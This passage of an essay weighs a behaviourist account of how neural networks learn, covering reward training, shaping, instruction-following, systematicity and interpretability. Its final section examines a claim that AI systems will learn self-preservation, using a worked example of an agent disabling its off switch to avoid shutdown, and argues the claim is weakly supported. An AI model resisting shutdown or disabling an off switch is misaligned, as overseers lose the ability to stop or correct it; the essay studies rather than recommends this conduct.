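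Each shortcut in the grammar was a fixed string, which the model could have memorised. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters simplified logical circuits. One simplification replaces "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" with "X", which is valid for any X and Y because the part in brackets is always false. Neither the worked examples nor the reward training required this simplification, yet the trained model applied it correctly in 7 of 9 test circuits. Before reward training, the model had used only simplifications shown in the examples.

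In both experiments, the length limit made the problems hard. With a higher limit, the original models might have solved many of them one step at a time. Training gave them a more compact procedure, which is a smaller improvement than the figures for 1,024 attempts suggest.

Other recent work supports the more sceptical side. *What Broke & Why* repeated the comparison over many attempts with a newer Qwen model and again found that the original overtook the trained one, though it tested only 30 problems. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reward training changes which answers a model gives without reshaping its internal representations of errors in arithmetic. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) also found that internal representations stay largely the same, but it offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Models improve mostly on easy problems. Training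 on hard problems can extend what they can solve, but it also makes them forget some easy ones. A model that gains ten hard problems and loses twelve easy ones therefore scores lower overall, even though it has learned something new.

### Shaping and partial credit

A model that fails every attempt at a problem gets no reward, like the cats that never worked the thumb latch. Behaviourists deal with this by shaping, or rewarding successive approximations to the response they want. To teach a rat to press a lever, a trainer may first give it food for turning toward the lever, then only for approaching it, then only for touching it, and finally only for pressing it. The press is new to the rat, although each step began as a variation on something it already did. From this point of view, teaching something new and strengthening something old are not entirely separate.

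Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, ran a similar experiment with a puzzle language based on an old computer game. The model had to write programs that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, for instance by accepting every robot whose tape contains a certain colour sequence. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of these problems in 128 attempts. Because it never wrote a perfect program, training that rewarded only perfect programs taught it nothing.

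The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of tests that a program passed. Performance improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 1% of the programs perfect. The researchers went back to rewarding only perfect programs. The model made little visible progress for about 450 steps, and then its success rate jumped. By the end of training it solved all the test problems, which used colour sequences that it had not trained on.

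Sun and colleagues call this jump grokking, but a network that groks has already memorised its training problems before the jump, whereas this model was still failing them. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a theory that explains such plateaus and jumps without memorisation. According to the theory, rewards for final answers become useful when training stays near the limit of what the model can do.

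Partial credit resembles shaping because it rewards programs that are nearly right and later stops rewarding them. However, someone shaping a rat watches it and raises the requirement many times, while Sun and colleagues raised it once. The term "reward shaping" is broader in machine learning. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), it covers any change to the reward that speeds up learning or steers behaviour without much altering which behaviour is best.

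Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) fitted training more closely to the learner in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured how many attempts a model needed to solve each maths problem, chose training problems of suitable difficulty, and measured again after each round. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. But each round also included a stronger model's worked solutions to about 20 hard problems, so some of the gain probably came from imitation.

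The harder part of shaping is knowing what counts as an approximation. Sun and colleagues tried two sets of intermediate puzzles of similar difficulty. In one, the programs had to recognise patterns of colours, and in the other, treat the colours as digits of a number. The model mastered the colour-sequence problems after the pattern puzzles, but not after the number puzzles. A trainer can see that a rat is getting closer to a lever, but whether one program is a step toward another depends on the procedures they share, which the law of effect doesn't identify.

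Even with partial credit, the model never wrote a perfect program for a harder family of puzzles. In another task, models that wrote programs to simulate bouncing balls received reward training on separate skills, such as handling a moving box or gravity. They then solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two of these skills, up from almost none, but still failed nearly all problems that required a different kind of solution. In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) found that models rewarded for two skills separately usually could not combine them. Reward training therefore seems able to build new procedures from familiar parts, at least when some early attempts earn some reward, but there is little evidence that it can produce parts the model lacks.

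### Instructions and changed rewards in people

A person can learn to avoid a loose step by tripping on it or by reading a warning sign. Skinner called behaviour learned the first way contingency-shaped, because its consequences produced it, and behaviour learned the second way rule-governed. Someone who relies on the sign can avoid a fall, but may keep avoiding the step after it has been fixed unless they test it now and then.

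In a typical experiment on how instructions affect learning from rewards, people press a button to earn points. The experimenter tells some of them how to press, for example slowly, and leaves the others to work it out for themselves. Later the experimenter changes what earns points without telling anyone. People who worked out how to press tend to adjust, while those who were instructed are more likely to keep following the instruction even though they now lose points by doing so.

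People may keep following an instruction after something else starts to earn more points because they rarely try anything else, so they never discover the change. Another explanation is that they have a long history of being better off when they did as they were told. They may also think the experimenter wants them to follow the instruction, however many points they earn.

### The same test with language models

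Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026), in *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, gave a task of this kind to four models that were at the frontier in January 2026: Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. In each of 80 rounds of rock–paper–scissors, the model chose whether to play against Sam or Alex. For the first 40 rounds, one opponent, say Sam, was the better choice, giving the model a 70% chance of winning, a 15% chance of a tie and a 15% chance of losing. For the last 40, the probabilities reversed, so Alex became the better choice.

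In half of the conditions, the prompt included a statement about the opponent who was easier to beat at first, such as "Sam is not very good at this game". The other conditions omitted it, so the researchers could separate its effect from a general slowness to switch. They also ran each version with the models' extended reasoning on and off.

All four models adapted less well to the change when they had received the statement. GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast kept almost rigidly to the original opponent. Gemini 3 Flash was more responsive, and Claude Opus 4.5 remained flexible. Extended reasoning had only a limited effect, which varied by model.

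A model that kept choosing to play Sam had plenty of evidence that it should switch. If reversing the probabilities meant that Sam now won 70% of games and lost only 15%, the model was almost five times as likely to lose each game against Sam as before. Three defeats in a row would be about 100 times as likely after the reversal as before it. Over the last 40 rounds, a model would win about 6 games on average if it stayed with Sam, compared with about 28 against Alex. It is reasonable to stay with Sam after the first few defeats, which could be bad luck, but not for nearly all of the 40 rounds.

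### A shared principle or training to obey

Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt suggest that insensitivity to changed contingencies is "system-general" rather than unique to humans. The similarity in behaviour could have several causes. Developers train models to follow instructions and to treat what the user tells them as reliable, so a model might well give one sentence from the user more weight than a run of defeats. Models also learn from text written by people, and may have picked up the human pattern from it.

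These explanations fit the differences between the models better than a general law of learning does. All four systems learn by gradient descent and face the same contingencies in this task, yet one was flexible and two were nearly rigid. Companies use different methods to train their models to follow instructions, which could easily produce such differences. In a related result, instruction training made the PaLM models less likely to adopt reversed labels from the examples in a prompt.

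A behaviourist could reply that training to obey explains the insensitivity in both people and models. On this account, people follow instructions because doing so has usually been rewarded, and reward training gives a model a similar history. The reply is plausible, but it narrows the claim from learning systems in general to learners that have been rewarded for following instructions. Testing the same model before and after instruction training would help to decide between the narrower and broader claims. If the version with only pretraining is just as rigid, training to obey cannot be the main cause. Researchers could also attribute the statement about Sam to an unreliable stranger, which should weaken its effect if the models are deferring to the user.

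A deeper problem with the comparison to people is that the models' parameters do not change during the game, so defeats do not strengthen or weaken any learned links. A model adapts, if at all, through in-context learning from the record of earlier rounds. The statement about Sam and the results of the games both reach it as text in a prompt, so the conflict is closer to one between two pieces of written evidence than to a person's conflict between what they were told and what they experienced.

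Bugallo's "rule-governed responding" needs no stated rule, unlike Skinner's "rule-governed behaviour". In Skinner's sense, GPT 5.2 showed more rule-governed behaviour than Claude Opus 4.5 because it kept to what the prompt said about Sam. But GPT 5.2 was worse at picking up the pattern in the results, the ability Bugallo's account is supposed to explain.

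## What the behaviourist account explains

Bugallo holds that a full explanation of a network's behaviour has four parts: how it learns, how much capacity it has, what "pre-wiring" it starts with, and what contingencies it has encountered. Pre-wiring is built-in structure that makes some things easier to learn than others, so a transformer's attention heads would count. On this view, rules need no separate explanation. Bugallo compares the behaviourists to Gregor Mendel, who worked out laws of heredity without knowing about genes.

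The behaviourist account focuses on things an experimenter can change, and it easily explains how a language model can produce new text. Each token the model writes becomes part of the prompt for the next one. A long answer is therefore a chain of responses, and familiar responses can combine into text nobody has written before. But this doesn't predict which new combinations a network will get right, and rival accounts are meant to do so.

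### Associative training, non-associative results

Rothschild agrees with Bugallo that training is largely associative. The same gradual correction of errors now trains networks to write, recognise pictures and play chess, which supports the associationists' old idea that one mechanism underlies most learning. This is a stronger claim than Bayesian theories make. They also describe all learning in one way, as updating hypotheses on evidence, but they need a new set of hypotheses for each subject.

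However, Rothschild thinks the result of this training "is not itself associationist". A model that works through a hard problem step by step is doing something more like reasoning than conditioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for this, because it treats associative learning and associative structure as separate matters. A child whose father always makes dinner when he comes home might just link the thought of him being home with the thought of dinner. Or the child might learn the proposition "if Daddy is home, dinner will come soon", from which the child could also infer that if no dinner is coming, Daddy isn't home.

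A system's design also affects what it can do. Developers train many image generators by adding noise to pictures and having a network predict the noise. To make a new picture, the system starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. Rothschild points out that this repeated removal has no counterpart in training. Bugallo could call this procedure pre-wiring, but then much of the explanation would come from the pre-wiring, and we can't tell from the principles of conditioning which kinds of pre-wiring will work.

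### Why Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted symbols

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks don't explain why anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". They called this feature of human thought systematicity. A symbolic system might represent the first sentence as introduced(Ann, Bill, Claire). Since it builds this from separate symbols, it can also build introduced(Bill, Claire, Ann). A network might represent each sentence as a whole, and then understanding one would not guarantee understanding the other. Goodale and Mascarenhas defend the argument in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026).

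Correct behaviour alone cannot answer this challenge. Suppose a language has only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A speaker who had memorised all four would make no mistakes, but memorisation would not explain why every speaker knows all four instead of, say, three. Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that symbolic systems are systematic by default. Such a system can have gaps, for instance if it lets only "a" come first, but they reply that this takes an extra restriction, which would need its own explanation.

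In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on many small invented languages, in which some words stand for coloured discs and others for instructions such as "repeat three times". They reported that their best version was perfectly systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas also tested this network, giving it 100 random strings in the kind of language that Lake and Baroni had used for testing. It interpreted 51 of them correctly however they assigned words to meanings, 24 correctly under only some assignments, and 25 correctly under none. Nobody has given people the same 100 strings, so the network's score can't be compared with a human one.

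### Symbols that networks learn

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view of what recent networks show. They argue that networks now do much of what psychologists used to cite as evidence that human minds work with symbols, so this behaviour is no longer good evidence that symbols are the mind's mechanism. For example, about 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 wrote had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data. Griffiths and colleagues still use symbols to describe the problem that a mind or network has to solve, because networks acquire these abilities from language, computer code and mathematics, which symbolic systems produced.

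It is also possible that networks learn symbols of their own. A network stores a sentence as a vector. If it simply added up one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same total, which is the problem that additive learners have with same and different. In the 1980s, Paul Smolensky proposed multiplying each word's vector, f, by a vector for its role in the sentence, r, before adding:

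representation = W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. W and b then stretch, rotate and shift the result. In the simplest case, W and b change nothing, and the words are single numbers: "cats" is 3 and "dogs" is 1. The subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). If we leave out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes (3, 1) and "dogs chase cats" becomes (1, 3).

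McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, fitted this equation to the internal vectors of seven language models. When they replaced a network's own vectors with the ones the equation gave, the network behaved largely as before. They also edited the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", changing the role of "clever" so that it described the lawyer, and the model then behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Across four kinds of task, such edits had the intended effect on GPT-OSS about 90% of the time. The equation also worked for word–role pairs left out of the fitting, such as "scientist" as a subject, so it is not just a list of such pairs.

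This helps answer whether designers have to build variables into a network or training can produce them, a question that the infant experiments of Marcus and colleagues left open. Training seems able to produce something close to variables. McCoy and colleagues think that networks are close to being symbol systems but don't fully qualify as them, partly because about one edit in ten failed. Their method is limited, though, because they had to guess the relevant roles beforehand and used tasks with a fixed structure.

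Learned roles don't fully answer Fodor and Pylyshyn either. McCoy and colleagues mention networks that were trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject and often made mistakes when it was an object. They suggest that a network may develop the right structure only for combinations it has trained on, in which case it would have symbols of a kind but also gaps that human minds supposedly lack. The result partly supports Bugallo, since gradient descent produced these roles without anyone writing them in. But a role that can combine with different words is hard to describe as a link between particular items.

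### When "reinforcement" explains nothing

Skinner tried to explain language by conditioning in *Verbal Behavior*. In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, Chomsky (1959) accepted that "stimulus", "response" and "reinforcement" have fairly clear meanings when a rat presses a bar for food, but argued that they lose those meanings elsewhere. According to Skinner, someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to subtle properties of the painting. But the person might have said "Clashes with the wallpaper" or "Hanging too low", and Skinner would then have had to name some other property. Since we only learn which stimulus controlled the response by hearing the response, we cannot use the stimulus to predict it.

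Chomsky made the same complaint about reinforcement. In Skinner's book, people find it reinforcing to talk to themselves, and writers find it reinforcing that readers may enjoy their work centuries later. If anything a person likes or hopes for counts as reinforcement, saying that reinforcement maintains a behaviour adds nothing to saying that the person wants to do it.

Bugallo thinks that large language models have refuted Chomsky's claim that language is too complex for associative learning. The models are strong evidence against that claim, but they don't address his complaint that behaviourist terms are empty. They also support his argument that children learn much of their language by listening and watching, without anyone carefully rewarding what they say. Pretraining teaches a model a language without rewarding anything it does.

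The same complaint applies to Bugallo's explanation of how Albert Einstein discovered relativity. Bugallo claims that Einstein found progress on certain problems reinforcing and had a brain with enough capacity and the right pre-wiring, but offers no evidence for the reinforcement or the pre-wiring apart from the discovery itself. If Einstein had become a great violinist instead, the same explanation would have worked equally well with "music" in place of "certain problems".

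Language models trained by reward are a better case for the behaviourist than either Einstein or Skinner's speakers. A program computes the reward, and researchers can look it up before they know what the model has learned, so "reinforced" has a meaning that doesn't depend on the result. The complaint about stimuli still applies, because a prompt has countless properties and any of them might have produced the answer. To find out which one did, an experimenter has to change one property and keep the others the same, as Li and Webb did when they reversed the tokens' roles.

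The word "associative" is harder to defend. A large enough network can compute almost anything, so if whatever it computes counts as associative, the word excludes almost nothing. Bugallo accepts that networks can compute anything and replies that what matters is what determines their behaviour. That seems right, but it means that "associative" can only be informative about how a network learns. In that sense the word does exclude some learners, such as one that writes down possible rules and tests them one by one. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics such as Fodor think that adding error correction to associationism already amounts to abandoning it.

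Rothschild sees a similar danger in saying that a system learns by "supervised learning", or from right answers. Almost any learning problem can be given some error signal, so the label alone explains little. The discovery was that the signal is good enough to learn from in language, image generation and games, which was not guaranteed. As a case where learning fails, Rothschild gives the example of deep networks trained on observations of moving bodies, which do not recover Newton's laws.

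### Predictions that could fail

A behaviourist can reply that the account has content because it predicts behaviour from training history. Lake and Baroni's network is a good example. In training, every instruction produced between two and eight discs. If the network had learned the rule "repeat n times", it should also manage nine. Someone who knew only its training history might expect it to fail outside that range and to do worse on lengths it had rarely seen. Goodale and Mascarenhas found both patterns. The network could not learn to repeat something nine times, or even once. A new version trained without length four could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, although its training included three and five.

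But a simple appeal to training history wrongly predicts one result of the same experiments. Longer outputs had been rarer in the original training, so more practice with them should have improved the longer repetitions. When Goodale and Mascarenhas made all lengths from two to eight equally common, however, the network struggled to generalise at all. It is also hard to see why training history would make colour matter. On one type of string, the original network was right 62% of the time when the colour it had to use in a new way was green and 16% when it was yellow.

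Networks trained on the same data can also learn different things, as Zhao and colleagues' six-layer networks did with English questions. A behaviourist can count the networks' random starting parameters as pre-wiring and the order of their data as history. That keeps the account consistent, but nobody could have used it to predict what each network would learn.

Pre-wiring can serve as an explanation rather than an excuse if someone measures it separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment by John Garcia and Robert Koelling in which rats drank flavoured water while a light and a sound were on. Rats then made ill by radiation learned to connect the illness with the taste, but not with the light and sound. Rats given electric shocks learned to connect the shock with the light and sound, but not with the taste. The taste had accompanied the shock just as reliably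 as the light and sound had, so contingency alone cannot explain the difference. Once psychologists knew about this bias, they could use it to predict what rats would learn next. Bugallo's account would need similar knowledge of what a given network design makes easy to learn.

The account's riskiest prediction is that if two networks have the same training history and design, the larger should follow the rule at least as reliably as the smaller. Li and Webb found the opposite when their two networks first mastered the ABA task. One comparison doesn't settle the matter, but it shows that the prediction can fail. To defend the prediction, a behaviourist would have to say beforehand how much training each network needs.

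### Whether it is futile to look inside

Bugallo considers it futile to study exactly how a network's internal structure produces a response, because many different structures could have produced the same response. Bugallo adds that an interpretability team at Google DeepMind has acknowledged that it may be impossible to fully reverse-engineer these systems.

Different structures can give the same answers to familiar questions but may give different answers to new ones, which is a reason to look inside a network. For example, the flip rate in Li and Webb's experiments revealed a switch that ordinary answers did not show. A partial measurement can help predict what a network will do next, even if complete reverse-engineering is impossible.

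McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the vector that a language model computes at the full stop. With vectors from the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the network was 71% accurate. When they replaced these vectors with the symbolic equation's approximations, accuracy rose to 96%, although the network had trained only on the originals. The best explanation seems to be that the model's vectors mix the symbolic structure with other material, and that the equation removes some of that material. Neither a test of whether GPT-OSS understands the sentences nor a list of the texts it was trained on could have shown this.

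Wurgaft and colleagues showed that training history is sometimes enough to predict what a network will do, but they studied small networks with a few well-defined tasks. A large language model's training history runs to trillions of tokens. Outsiders often cannot see this data, and it is no easier to analyse than the model's parameters.

Bugallo's framework counts inner activity as behaviour, so it gives little reason to avoid internal measurements. Researchers can record a network's activity far more completely than Skinner could record anyone's thoughts. The comparison with Mendel also weakens the claim that such measurements are futile. Mendel found his laws without knowing about chromosomes, but chromosomes later explained why some traits tend to be inherited together, contrary to one of those laws.

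### Whether the law of effect leads to self-preservation

Bugallo also argues that AI systems will inevitably learn to preserve themselves. A system has to survive to receive its reward, and Bugallo thinks learned associations will easily capture this simple rule and override whatever values developers try to instil. AI researchers have a related worry called instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals may all try to keep running because most goals are easier to achieve that way.

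The argument applies only to training that follows the law of effect, which excludes pretraining. It also assumes that during reward training, some of the system's responses affected whether it kept running, and that this affected its reward. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing a task and 0 if someone switches it off first. If it has a 10% chance of being switched off whatever it does, its expected reward is always 0.9. Training then does not favour any response over another, so the agent learns nothing about how to survive even though its reward depends on surviving.

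Now suppose that the agent can disable the off switch, which lowers the risk to 2%. Disabling the switch has an expected reward of 0.98, compared with 0.9 for leaving it alone. If the agent disables it with probability p, reward training pushes up the score of that response by an average of

p(1 − p) × (0.98 − 0.90)

This is 0.02 if p is 50%, but only about 0.0008 if p is 1%. If the agent never tries to disable the switch, the push is zero.

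Bugallo gives no evidence that any system's training has met these conditions. Ordinary reward training on maths problems doesn't meet them, because a model's answer doesn't affect whether the model keeps running. Training on longer tasks could meet them. An agent that crashes the computer it is working on may lose its reward, so it could learn to avoid crashes. To support Bugallo's conclusion, this habit would also have to generalise much further, to resisting people who want to switch the agent off.

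The comparison with animals is of limited help in explaining how AI systems might learn self-preservation. An animal that dies learns nothing from its death, so much of its tendency to avoid danger must come from natural selection. Bugallo describes a kind of natural selection among AI designs, but researchers do the selecting, and they have no obvious reason to prefer systems that resist being replaced. In one way, though, an AI system could learn self-preservation more directly than an animal, because its parameters are kept when a training attempt ends early, so training can weaken the responses that led to the shutdown.

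The argument's least supported claim is that learned associations must override the developers' values. Developers instil values largely by training, which changes the same parameters as forming associations does, though Bugallo contrasts artificially configured values with associations that form organically. If developers also give the agent in the example a reward of 1 for stopping when asked, its expected reward is 1 whether or not it disables the switch, so disabling it has no advantage. The law of effect can strengthen either resistance or compliance, depending on what developers reward.

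A model might still try to keep running for other reasons. It could work out that it cannot finish a task if someone switches it off, or it could imitate characters in its training text who fight to stay alive. Either could happen even if survival never affected reward during training, so researchers cannot use the law of effect to estimate how likely each is and would have to test models instead.
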